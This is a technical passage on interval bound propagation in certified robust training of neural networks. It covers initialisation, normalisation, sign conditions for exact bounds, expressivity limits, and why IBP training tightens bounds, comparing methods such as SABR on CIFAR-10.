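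For example, suppose a network has six affine layers, 512 inputs per neuron, inputs of typical size 1 and ε = 8/255. After the first layer, the signal has a standard deviation of 0.11 and the intervals have a radius of 0.063. After the sixth, the radius is still 0.063, but the signal's standard deviation is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so before training the network gives practically the same output for every image.

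Shi and colleagues prove that the variance of the upper and lower bounds neither vanishes nor explodes under their scheme. The bounds keep their size because the interval widths stay stable, while the signal inside the intervals shrinks.

### Why constant widths still help

Training minimises a loss that depends on the absolute width of the bounds, rather than minimising the overestimation factor. IBP training computes the cross-entropy loss from the worst logit differences that the bounds allow, and for large differences this loss is roughly equal to the difference.

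If the example network has ten outputs and starts from PyTorch's default weights, without biases, its last layer's intervals have a radius of about 2,000. The initial loss is about 2,700, compared with ln 10, or 2.30, for guessing uniformly among ten classes. Enlarging the weights of any one layer by 1% would raise the loss by about 27, so the gradient mostly pushes the intervals to narrow and contains almost no information for telling images apart. With IBP initialisation, the same network starts at a loss of about 2.38.

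De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, show how severe the growth can be in a deeper network. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a short schedule from the adversarial training literature, which lacks the usual precautions of certified training. The IBP loss exceeded 10¹⁷ in the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Training on the IBP loss alone aborted because of numerical problems. Training did not abort with a loss that combines IBP and adversarial training on a logarithmic scale, and the IBP loss fell to 2.67 by the second epoch.

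The same group also tried a remedy that takes less computation, a penalty on the product of all the |W| matrices applied to the input widths, leaving out the ReLUs. This product grows so fast with depth that the penalty's coefficient has to be tiny. On CIFAR-10 the tuned values were 10⁻⁸ for a five-layer network, 10⁻¹⁰ for a seven-layer one and 10⁻²⁴ for the 18-layer one.

Before IBP initialisation, the usual way to deal with bound growth was a long warmup. Training starts with ordinary images, then ε rises slowly from 0 to its target so that the weights can adapt while the boxes are still small. Shi and colleagues regard this as a slow way to find a better initialisation.

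### Batch normalisation

The fading signal is a separate problem, especially early in the warmup, when ε is small and certified training is close to ordinary training. Batch normalisation fixes this by subtracting each neuron's mean after an affine layer, dividing by its standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift. In IBP training, the mean and standard deviation come from unperturbed images, and the layer applies the same operation to both ends of the interval. This step is exact because it handles each neuron separately.

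Normalisation undoes the effect of a smaller weight scale. If we divide a layer's weights by 10, the standard deviation of its outputs falls tenfold, and dividing by that standard deviation restores both the signal and the interval to their old size. In a network with normalisation after every layer, the choice of σ therefore does not affect the normalised boxes at initialisation. Their width grows by a factor of at least about √(n/π) per layer for any σ, because the interval grows that much relative to the signal.

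Shi and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation can weaken the effect of their IBP initialisation. For a CNN7 with full normalisation, they report the logarithm of the last layer's average interval width divided by the input interval width. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with the default weights and 11.56 with IBP initialisation. By the fourth epoch the values were 11.90 and 11.24. If these are natural logarithms, IBP initialisation made the intervals about 110 times narrower in the first epoch, but less than 2 times narrower by the fourth.

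An effect at the last layer is compatible with the cancellation, since the measured widths may still depend on the scale of weights that have no normalisation after them. The optimiser probably contributes as well. The experiments used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005, and its first steps change each weight by roughly that amount. In the largest layer, this is more than six times the standard deviation of the initial weights, so a few steps overwrite them.

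Normalisation has another benefit in IBP training. Inactive neurons contribute no width, so switching neurons off is an easy way to lower the loss. Too many dead neurons leave the network with little capacity. Shi and colleagues trained a CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with and without the two halves of the normalisation step:

| Subtract the mean | Divide by the standard deviation | Always active neurons | Always inactive neurons | Verified error |
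|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 7.4% | 90.6% | 69.9% |
| yes | no | 13.5% | 84.7% | 68.1% |
| no | yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| yes | yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 65.6% |

Verified error is the share of test images for which the bounds do not prove that the answer is correct throughout the box. Even with full normalisation, three quarters of the neurons were off for every input in the box.

### Warmup penalties and residual connections

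Training changes the weights, so a good initial scale does not last. Shi and colleagues therefore add two penalties during the warmup. The first is zero for a hidden layer whose average interval width is at most twice that of the input. Above that it rises towards a fixed maximum, so a layer with exploding bounds can't dominate the loss. The second applies when either the active or the inactive neurons of a layer contribute more than twice as much as the other group to the mean or the variance of the interval centres. Both penalties fade out as ε approaches its target, and the final phase uses the IBP loss alone.

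The width penalty depends on normalisation because training could otherwise satisfy the penalty by shrinking all the network's values, which narrows the boxes without helping to prove anything new. Normalisation holds the signal at a fixed size, so the boxes can narrow only if the weights change in some way other than scale.

Residual networks need one more correction, because a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output and IBP adds the two widths. If the layer's gain is 1, the sum is twice as wide as the input, however many inputs the neurons have. Ten such connections in a row widen the box about 1,000 times. Shi and colleagues suggest halving the weights that follow each connection.

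This too fixes only the size of the interval, because IBP still treats the two summands as independent. Suppose a layer computes −h/2 from its input h. The residual connection then outputs h − h/2 = h/2, which has half the width of h, but IBP returns an interval 1.5 times as wide as h. That is three times the true width, and halving the sum doesn't change the ratio.

### What it achieved in 2021

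On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a CNN7 trained this way reached a verified error of 65.03% after 160 epochs in the best of five runs, which averaged 65.58%. Gowal and colleagues had reached 68.44% after 3,200 epochs, and the best earlier result for a conventional convolutional network was 66.62% after 2,000. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, at ε = 1/255, the new method reached 82.36% in 80 epochs, compared with 84.14% in 800. All these methods greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, and the new networks' average error on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images was 51.72%.

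Shi and colleagues also trained the CNN7 with parts of the method removed. The table gives the average verified error over five runs of 160 epochs:

| Batch normalisation | IBP initialisation | Width penalty | Balance penalty | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no | 69.43% |
| convolutions only | no | no | no | 69.21% |
| all layers | no | no | no | 67.01% |
| all layers | yes | no | no | 67.63% |
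| all layers | yes | yes | no | 66.74% |
| all layers | yes | no | yes | 66.46% |
| all layers | no | yes | yes | 66.34% |
| all layers | yes | yes | yes | 65.58% |

The largest single improvement, 2.2 percentage points, came from normalising the hidden fully connected layer, which earlier networks had left unnormalised. With this change alone, plain IBP training came within half a point of the best earlier result in a twelfth of the epochs. IBP initialisation made results slightly worse on its own, but improved them by 0.76 points when combined with both penalties, more than the variation between runs would explain. Shi and colleagues attribute its poor result when used alone to the fading signal and the small ε early in warmup. In a deeper network on TinyImageNet, where the boxes explode more severely, they found that the initialisation helped more, especially in the early epochs.

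Other experiments fit the view that the method controls the size of the bounds without making IBP less loose. At ε = 2/255, it lowered the verified error of IBP training from 48.75% to 47.15%, but training that kept using CROWN's tighter bounds to the end reached 43.61%. Adding the initialisation and the penalties to CROWN-IBP, which combines the two kinds of bounds during the warmup, did not change the results significantly.

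The recipe is still in use. De Palma and colleagues write that certified training relies on shallow networks, together with this initialisation and regularisation, to keep the bounds from growing too fast. In a preprint dated August 2026, Kaulen and colleagues credit the initialisation, normalisation and penalties with shorter schedules and better results, and report that all state-of-the-art methods use the penalties. They also retuned plain IBP training for the CNN7 at ε = 8/255. One of their networks reached a certified accuracy of 35.09%, against 34.97% for the best 2021 run, and classified 52.59% of unperturbed images correctly, against 48.94%. The 2021 and 2026 studies both tuned their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues found that tuning on separate images gave worse results, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

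### When extra width cannot help

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that a wide enough network can still learn when its interval bounds start out too loose, as long as the perturbations are small. Their proof does not hold for larger perturbations, however wide the network is.

The analysis covers a two-class classifier with d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. The first-layer weights start as standard normal numbers. The output is the sum of the hidden values, each with a fixed random sign, divided by √m. Training changes only the first layer, using gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The analysis assumes that no allowed perturbation can make two training examples parallel. Convergence means that IBP certifies every training example, so its bounds correctly show that the network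 is robust on those examples.

The proof compares the time needed to certify everything with the time available before the weights move too far from their starting values. While the weights stay close to those values, the IBP loss falls exponentially. With m hidden neurons, the available time grows like √m. The needed time grows with the initial loss, which contains a term proportional to √m · d · ε because IBP adds up the widths of all m hidden neurons and dividing by √m cancels only part of the sum. For a large ε, the needed time therefore grows with √m as fast as the available time does, so adding neurons does not help.

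At initialisation, the IBP lower bound on the margin (the output in favour of the correct class) averages about −0.4 · √m · d · ε, where m is the number of hidden neurons, d is the number of input pixels and ε is the perturbation radius. For images with 784 pixels and ε = 0.04, this is −560 with 2,000 hidden neurons and −3,500 with 80,000. The output itself does not grow with m, because its positive and negative terms cancel.

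Write N for the number of training examples, p for the allowed probability of failure, and λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how similarly the training examples act on the weights at the start. Leaving out constant factors, the proof requires

ε < p²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · N⁴) and m ≥ ( d^1.5 · N⁴ / (p²λ₀² − ε · d^2.5 · N⁴) )².

As ε approaches its limit, the denominator of the second condition approaches zero and the required width goes to infinity. A further limit on ε keeps the hidden neurons from switching on or off too often during training. The versions given here follow from the steps of the proof and differ from the printed theorem in two places. The printed theorem has a plus sign in the denominator of the second condition, which would mean that larger perturbations need fewer neurons, and it has N³ instead of N⁴ in the limit on ε.

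The theorem's guarantee covers only very small radii. With 1,000 training images of 784 pixels, λ₀ can't be much larger than 400, so ignoring constants, ε would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem describes how ε and m interact, but it can't be used to predict which radii work in practice.

Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to tell handwritten twos from fives, with ε fixed throughout. At ε = 0.04, the training error remained far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fit on their graphics card. At larger values of ε, the networks did no better than guessing. Practical certified training works at ε = 0.3 on the same kind of images, but it raises ε gradually, which the theorem does not model.

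Using the scale of IBP initialisation in this network would mean dividing by something proportional to m instead of √m. The initial loss would then no longer grow with the network's width. The proof does not cover this case because the time available for training depends on the same scale.

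## Which sign patterns cause no overestimation?

Shrinking the initial weights leaves the overestimation factor unchanged, but changing their signs can reduce it to 1. Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if its layer-wise and optimal boxes are the same for every input box. Their Lemma 3.3 determines which two-layer linear networks have this property.

### One sign for every input-output pair

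The two boxes have radii |W₂||W₁|r and |W₂W₁|r. If only input j varies, these radii depend only on column j of |W₂||W₁| and |W₂W₁|, so the boxes coincide for every r only if the two matrices agree in every entry. We can therefore compare the matrices one input and one output at a time.

For a given pair, let P be the sum of the positive path products and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The true effect of the input on the output has size |P − N|, while IBP uses P + N. The difference is

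(P + N) − |P − N| = 2 · min(P, N).

By the triangle inequality, this difference is never negative, and by the formula it is zero only if P or N is zero. A two-layer linear network is therefore propagation invariant if and only if no input-output pair has both a positive and a negative path product. Path products may be zero, and different pairs may have different signs.

Networks without negative weights meet this condition at any depth, because every path product is positive or zero and |W| is simply W.

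### Negative weights that do no harm

If a linear network meets the condition, reversing the signs of all weights into and out of one hidden neuron keeps its bounds exact. Every path through that neuron contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the two reversals cancel and every path product stays the same. The network still computes the same function, but it now has negative weights.

The bounds also stay exact if all the weights from one input, or all the weights into one output, change sign. This changes the function, but for each affected input-output pair it flips the sign of every path product, so the products still share one sign.

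Every propagation-invariant two-layer linear network with no zero weights comes from a network with positive weights through these reversals. For any input j and output i, the paths through hidden neurons k and 1 must have the same sign, so W₂[i,k]/W₂[i,1] must have the same sign as W₁[k,j]/W₁[1,j]. The first ratio does not depend on j and the second does not depend on i, so this sign is the same for all inputs and outputs. Neuron k's weights therefore either all have the same signs as neuron 1's or all have the opposite signs. Reversing the neurons with opposite signs, and then the inputs and outputs with negative weights, makes every weight positive.

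The matrix H from the earlier examples has rows with signs (+, +) and (+, −), which are neither equal nor opposite. A network with H as its first layer therefore cannot be exact if its second layer has no zeros.

The following two networks differ in the sign of a single weight:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (1, −2), (−3, 1) | (1, −2), (−3, −1) |
| W₂ | (2, −1), (−1, 4) | (2, −1), (−1, 4) |
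| W₂W₁ | (5, −5), (−13, 6) | (5, −3), (−13, −2) |
| Product of the absolute values | (5, 5), (13, 6) | (5, 5), (13, 6) |
| True output radii for input radius 1 | 10 and 19 | 8 and 15 |
| IBP output radii | 10 and 19 | 10 and 19 |

IBP is exact for the first network, even though half of its weights are negative. In the second network, the two paths from x₂ to the first output have products −4 and 1, so P = 1 and N = 4, and IBP overestimates the effect of x₂ by 2.

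### How many signs are free

Theorem 3.4 of Mao and colleagues gives a test that uses only the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁. If the network is propagation invariant, then for any two inputs and two outputs, the product of the four entries of W₂W₁ that connect them is positive, provided none of the weights on the connecting paths is zero.

The proof uses the four paths through any one hidden neuron. Together, these paths contain only four different weights, each appearing twice, so the product of the four path products is a square and therefore positive. In a propagation-invariant network, each end-to-end entry has the same sign as its path products, so the product of the four entries is also positive.

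In the table, the four entries multiply to 1,950 for the network that passes and to −390 for the one that fails. A positive product does not guarantee exact bounds. If W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) and all entries of W₂ are 1, both rows of W₂W₁ are (2, 0.5), all positive, but IBP still uses 1.5 instead of 0.5 for the second input.

The signs of any three entries in such a block determine the fourth. Given the signs in one row and one column, repeated use of this rule determines every other sign in the matrix (Corollary A.1). A row and a column of a d × d matrix together have 2d − 1 entries, so only that number of the d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 of 10,000.

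This severely restricts the functions the network can represent. Any two outputs must move in the same direction for every input or in opposite directions for every input. With ten classes, at least five logits would have to rise and fall together as any pixel changes, differing only in how much.

The count assumes no weight is zero. If W₁ is the identity matrix, only one path connects each input-output pair, so W₂ can have any signs, but the first layer does nothing. In deeper networks, more paths must have the same sign. With 100 neurons in every layer, a two-layer network has 100 paths per pair and a five-layer network has 100 million.

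Even a propagation-invariant network can have loose bounds on the differences between logits. Suppose W₁ and W₂ both have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the inputs have radius 1. IBP is exact for each logit, but the difference between the logits is x₁ − x₂, which has a true radius of 2. The verifier still gets a radius of 6 when it subtracts the rows of W₂ first, because the subtraction produces the row (1, −1). To certify a classifier exactly, the path products for these differences must also agree in sign.

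### Monotone ReLU networks

The sign condition also guarantees exact bounds when ReLUs, or any other increasing activation functions, follow the hidden layers. To compute an output's upper bound, IBP in effect sets each input to its upper end along paths with a positive product and to its lower end along paths with a negative one. The bound can be too high only if different paths use opposite ends of the same input. If all paths from each input to that output have products of the same sign, one corner of the input box matches the ends used along every path, and the network reaches the bound there. The same holds for the lower bound.

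Such a network is monotone in each input, so if raising an input increases a given output for one image, it cannot decrease that output for another. The network therefore cannot compute |x| or treat a bright pixel as evidence for a class in one image and against it in another.

In a ReLU network, reversing a hidden neuron's signs also changes the function, because it replaces ReLU(h) with −ReLU(−h), which is zero for positive h and equals h for negative h. The bounds stay exact, and the change can be useful. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that networks with non-negative weights and the usual convex activations, such as ReLU, can represent only convex functions. They can't represent a function that rises and then levels off, such as one that clips its input to the range from 0 to 1.

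We can use ReLUs to clip x to [0, 1] in two ways. The first, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has two paths with opposite signs, and for x in [0, 2] IBP returns [−1, 2]. The second, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), has a single path whose two minus signs cancel, and for the same inputs IBP returns the exact range, [0, 1].

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a four-layer ReLU network with only non-positive weights can approximate any continuous monotone function. ReLU networks with only non-negative weights cannot do this. IBP is exact for both designs because all path products agree in sign. Researchers also use monotone networks outside classification. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) trains networks with non-negative weights to produce safety certificates for systems with several interacting parts.

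### Subtracting one monotone network from another

A network can represent non-monotone functions with opposing signs in just one place. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as Φ₊ − Φ₋, the difference of two monotone subnetworks. Each subnetwork computes its outputs with |W|, while training adjusts the unconstrained W. A third of the hidden neurons use ReLU(h), a third −ReLU(−h), and a third tanh, a smooth increasing function that levels off at both ends.

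For an input box with lower corner l and upper corner u, the output must lie in

[Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u), Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l)].

Computing this interval takes only two ordinary forward passes, one at each corner. IBP returns the same interval because it is exact for each subnetwork and then subtracts the two intervals as if they were independent, so all the overestimation comes from that subtraction.

The amount of overestimation depends on how the network splits its function. Fingerhut and colleagues use the function 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Splitting it into x minus 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives the interval [−2, 2]. Splitting it into min(x, 1) minus ReLU(x − 1) gives [−1, 1], which is half as wide. No split into two monotone functions can do better, because the interval is at least as wide as the function's total variation. For a function of one input, the total variation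 is the sum of all its rises and falls, here 1 + 1 = 2. The true range has width 1, so the best possible overestimation factor is 2. On a box where the function only rises or only falls, the total variation equals the width of the range, and a suitable split makes the interval exact.

The experiments cover only regression. The constrained networks learned a wavy function of one variable, a version of it with up to 100 inputs, the motion of a pendulum, and the levels of two connected water tanks. Fingerhut and colleagues compared them with unconstrained networks of about the same size using R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains. The average R² differed by at most 0.011 in any setting, but this can still be a large relative difference in error. On the wavy function, the unconstrained network with four layers left 0.02% of the variation unexplained, and the constrained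 one left about 1%. With two layers, the constrained network was slightly more accurate.

For input intervals of radius 0.05, the networks trained on the wavy function had average overestimation factors of 3.58 with two layers, 1.17 with four and 1.05 with eight. If anything, these figures are slightly too high, because Fingerhut and colleagues estimated the true range from samples. Unlike in random networks with mixed signs, depth did not loosen the bounds. Adding a small penalty on interval width during training reduced the factor for a three-layer network from 1.82 to 1.02 without reducing accuracy, while a penalty 100 times larger lowered R² from 0.985 to 0.939.

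The non-negative weights also require a smaller initial scale, because their contributions never cancel. Fingerhut and colleagues start with an average weight of 1.4/n for a neuron with n inputs, instead of the usual scale of 1/√n. IBP initialisation also uses 1/n scaling, but its weights have random signs, so the signal partly cancels and fades. With non-negative weights, the signal adds up without cancellation, as the interval does, and keeps its size.

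Fingerhut and colleagues report that IBP intervals were 1.49 times wider than two-corner intervals at two layers and 1.15 times wider at eight, but for a different architecture, in which each subnetwork adds a steep enough increasing linear function to an ordinary network whose slope has a fixed limit. The sum is monotone even though the weights inside have mixed signs, so the two-corner interval is still valid. IBP's interval is wider because IBP ignores cancellation between opposing paths within the subnetworks. IBP's full overestimation can be larger than these factors, because they don't compare its interval with the true range. The fall from 1.49 to 1.15 is also weak evidence that depth helps, because R² for this architecture fell from 0.973 at two layers to 0.752 at eight.

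### Functions that no network can make exact

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network, however many neurons it has, can make IBP exact for a non-monotone function.

The one-input case shows the main idea. Suppose the network returns the same output v at two inputs a and b, and let p and q be the values of its last hidden layer there. The output layer is affine, so it also returns v at the midpoint between p and q. IBP's hidden box for [a, b] contains this midpoint, even if no input produces it. If p and q differ in every coordinate, the midpoint lies strictly inside the box, so the hidden box for a slightly narrower input interval contains it too. If a hidden neuron has the same value at a and b, the same argument applies first to that neuron, one layer earlier. IBP therefore reports v as a possible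 output for an interval strictly between a and b. This is an overestimate if the function is always above v or always below v between a and b.

IBP overestimates on some intervals for every network that computes |x|, because |x| equals t at both −t and t and is smaller in between. For every t > 0, IBP's upper bound is too high on some interval inside (−t, t), however many layers or neurons the network has. The underlying theorem applies to any feed-forward ReLU network with any number of inputs, including convolutional and residual networks.

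Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that every monotone piecewise-linear function of one variable can be computed by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are exact everywhere. The network adds up clipped steps like the one above. This completes the one-variable case, where exact IBP is possible for a piecewise-linear function if and only if the function is monotone.

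Some monotone functions of two inputs cannot be computed by any finite ReLU network with exact interval bounds. One is max(x, y), even though finding its range over a box takes only two evaluations. The usual formula, y + ReLU(x − y), gives [0, 2] when x and y range over [0, 1], which is twice the true width. So no ReLU network that meets the sign condition can compute max(x, y) exactly, although such a network can approximate it as closely as we like. Tighter methods that approximate each ReLU separately also cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y).

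### Three points that IBP cannot fully certify

Mirman and colleagues apply their theorem to a classifier with one input and three data points, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be positive for the middle point, which belongs to one class, and negative for the outer two, which belong to the other. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier would classify all three correctly under any perturbation smaller than 1.

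A network with one hidden layer can do this, but no ReLU network lets IBP prove it for every radius below 1. Such a network would have to change sign at −1 and 1, so its output would be 0 at both points and positive in between. By the theorem, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them would include 0, so IBP could not prove that the output is positive there.

Networks with a single hidden layer have a stronger limit. Suppose the data points are still 2 apart but their classes alternate along a longer line, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove any such network robust on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible radius, the proof fails for 25 or more points, however many neurons the layer has.

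### Approximation to any accuracy

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region.

Their construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice. Each subnetwork clips its output, so its interval is never wider than the slice's height. Slices well below f's minimum on the input box are full and slices well above its maximum are empty, and IBP computes both exactly. The slices in between range from empty to full over the box, so their intervals are also exact. Only the few slices near the minimum and maximum can add error, and together they add at most δ at each end.

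The two results are compatible because δ can be as small as we like but never zero. For |x|, a network can keep the error below 0.001 on every interval, but on an interval much narrower than 0.001, that error can be many times the true width. The overestimation factor can therefore still be large on small boxes.

The same applies to the three data points. For IBP to prove robustness for every perturbation up to 0.99, we can approximate 1 − |x| with an error below 0.01. For 0.999, we need a different network with an error below 0.001. Each radius below 1 has a network that works, but no single network works for all of them.

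Baader and colleagues prove that these networks exist but give no method for training them. Their construction also grows very quickly with the number of inputs, because it places bump-shaped functions on boxes of a grid. With ten grid points per input, there are 55 intervals for one input, 3,025 boxes for two and 55^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Mirman and colleagues also cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form that interval analysis can verify is NP-hard.

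## What happens to the overestimation during training?

Training on interval bounds (IBP training) removes most of the overestimation. The output intervals can be thousands or millions of times too wide in a randomly initialised network, but after IBP training they can come within a few per cent of the true range. Training only on adversarially perturbed images leaves the intervals hundreds of times too wide.

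Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They measured local tightness, which is the optimal radius divided by the IBP radius for very small boxes around the images. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves the classification correct throughout the box.

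| Training method | ε | Tightness | 1 ÷ tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 110 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 30 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 5.5 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 1.25 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 140 | 69.3% | not reported |
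| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 18 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 8 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 1.05 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 1.02 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

COLT trains against a tighter kind of bound instead of intervals. IBP-R mainly uses adversarial training and adds interval bounds as a weak penalty. The accuracies for these two methods come from earlier publications.

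At both values of ε, the tighter the network a method produces, the lower its standard accuracy. At 2/255, the IBP-trained network is about 800 times tighter than the adversarially trained one, but its standard accuracy is 18 percentage points lower. Every method produces tighter networks at the larger ε.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network at many radii ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP and SABR, tightness rose with ε until it reached 0.98, so the networks were almost propagation invariant. With adversarial training, tightness hardly changed.

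### Why training on intervals aligns signs

A linear classifier with a single input shows how this happens. Suppose the output should be positive when the input is x and negative when it is −x, for some x above ε. Let P and N again be the total sizes of the positive and negative path products, with P larger than N. The output is (P − N) times the input, so the true worst-case margin in a box of radius ε is (P − N)(x − ε). IBP subtracts a radius of (P + N)ε from the margin at the centre and gets

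(P − N)x − (P + N)ε = (P − N)(x − ε) − 2εN.

The IBP margin is the true worst-case margin minus 2εN, so training on the IBP loss is like training on the exact worst case with an added penalty on the paths that oppose the overall effect.

For example, let x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. A network with P = 1 and N = 0 computes the same function as one with P = 10 and N = 9, and both have a true worst-case margin of 0.4. IBP gives 0.4 for the first and −1.4 for the second. Ordinary and adversarial training depend only on P − N, so they do not favour either network. IBP training favours the first, which has a tightness of 1, compared with 1/19 for the second.

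A network with one input and one output can drop its opposing paths without losing anything. In a real network, each hidden neuron lies on paths between many inputs and outputs, so a weight that creates a helpful path for one pair can create an opposing path for another. Removing the opposing paths then changes the function. By the sign condition of the previous section, a network without any opposing paths can represent only a restricted set of functions. This restriction probably causes much of the lost accuracy.

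An experiment by De Palma and colleagues fits this explanation. Their penalty on the product of the |W| matrices is the sum of P + N over all inputs and outputs. Adding it to adversarial training of an 18-layer residual network lowered the IBP loss to about the same value as training that includes the IBP loss directly. A strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights did not have a comparable effect, so small weights alone do not explain the result. However, they reported the IBP loss and not tightness, and the loss also depends on the size of the outputs.

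In ReLU networks, tightness can also rise because neurons switch off, which leaves fewer paths to cancel. This effect is probably small. In the CNN7 networks of Müller and colleagues, 37% of the neurons were active after adversarial training and 26% after IBP training. If the signs were random, this would change the overestimation by a factor of about 1.2 per hidden layer. Over the three hidden layers of the four-layer network, the combined factor would be less than 2, while the measured factor is 800. The rest must come from paths that agree in sign, or from weights so close to zero that the opposing paths hardly matter.

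### What Theorem 3.9 proves

Mao and colleagues give a more general argument in Theorem 3.9, which covers deep linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average cross-entropy loss computed from IBP bounds at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. Under the theorem's conditions, the gradients with respect to the weights satisfy

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. R(ε) − R(0) is the part of the loss that comes from the box. A small gradient step that lowers this part never lowers tightness. In other words, a small step of IBP training raises tightness at least as much as a small step of ordinary training from the same weights. The theorem does not establish that tightness rises overall, because the gradient of the ordinary loss may lower it.

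The conditions are strong. Let W* be the matrix of true effects, |W_L⋯W₁|, and W† the matrix that IBP uses, |W_L|⋯|W₁|. The first condition is that tightness has the same value τ for every input-output pair, and that this remains so as the weights change. The second is that no input exceeds 1 in absolute value. The third is that, for every pair,

‖∇W*ᵢⱼ‖ / W*ᵢⱼ ≤ c · ‖∇W†ᵢⱼ‖ / W†ᵢⱼ

for a small enough constant c. The value c = 1/(1 + 4M) is sufficient, where M is the largest row sum of W*. For M = 10, this is about 2.4%.

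The third condition requires that changing the weights alters the true effects far less, in relative terms, than it alters IBP's sums. Tightness is the ratio W*/W†, so under this condition any weight change that raises tightness must do so mostly by shrinking W†. The IBP radii then fall, and the logits change too little to cancel the benefit.

In a two-layer linear network whose weights can all vary freely, however, the third condition never holds. W†ᵢⱼ is the sum of |bₖaₖ| over the hidden neurons k, and W*ᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the sum of bₖaₖ. For both, the derivative with respect to aₖ is bₖ or −bₖ, and the derivative with respect to bₖ is aₖ or −aₖ, so the two gradients have the same length. Dividing the gradient of W* by W* and the gradient of W† by W† makes the left side larger than the right side without c by exactly the overestimation factor, so no c below 1 can satisfy the inequality.

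The condition doesn't rule out deeper networks in the same way, but typical random ones don't meet it either. In random three-layer networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer, the left side is usually more than ten times the right side without c. When paths cancel, the true effect is a small difference between two large sums, so a small change in the weights can change it by a large percentage.

The theorem holds under its conditions, but it does not explain how training turns a random network into one with tight bounds. The measurements and the 2εN penalty in the single-input case are better evidence of how this happens.

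### A smaller box around an attacked image

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, allows control over how strongly training aligns signs. It applies interval bounds to a small part of the input box, chosen in three steps:

1. An attack with projected gradient descent looks for the point in the full box with the highest loss.
2. The small box gets a radius of λε, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
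3. If the small box would stick out of the full one, SABR moves its centre inwards until it fits.

With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.4, the small box has a radius of 3.2/255. If the attack has raised a pixel by the full 8/255, the centre of the box therefore moves back to 4.8/255 above the pixel's original value. The interval for this pixel then runs from 1.6/255 to 8/255 above the original and still includes the attacked value.

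IBP bounds for the small box don't cover the rest of the full box, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the full box after training. The method is IBP training at λ = 1 and becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0.

Müller and colleagues split the loss for a misclassified worst case into the margin at the centre of the box and the IBP radius of that margin. A smaller box reduces this radius, which leaves more room for training to improve accuracy. The radius usually shrinks more than proportionally, because smaller boxes lose a larger share of their width in the ReLU layers when most neurons have negative centres.

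In the single-input classifier, the attack lowers the input from x to x − ε, and SABR then moves the centre back to x − (1 − λ)ε. The IBP margin of the small box works out as

(P − N)(x − ε) − 2λεN.

The first term is the true worst-case margin over the full box for any λ. The penalty on opposing paths is proportional to λε, the radius of the box that SABR propagates. If this also holds in real networks, tightness should depend much more on λε than on ε.

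Mao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with three values of λ and many values of ε. Tightness varied with λε rather than with ε alone. By this rule, training at ε = 8/255 with λ = 0.25 should give a network about as tight as IBP training at 2/255. The pattern was the same on MNIST, except at ε above 0.2. For a given box size, the networks trained at smaller ε were slightly tighter.

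A related method, STAPS, also replaces part of the interval calculation with an attack. It propagates a small box through the first layers, then attacks the remaining layers by searching the resulting box for the values that most increase the loss. Mao and colleagues found that leaving more ReLU layers to the attack lowered tightness and raised standard and certified accuracy, although the range was narrower than with SABR.

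### How much tightness a proof needs

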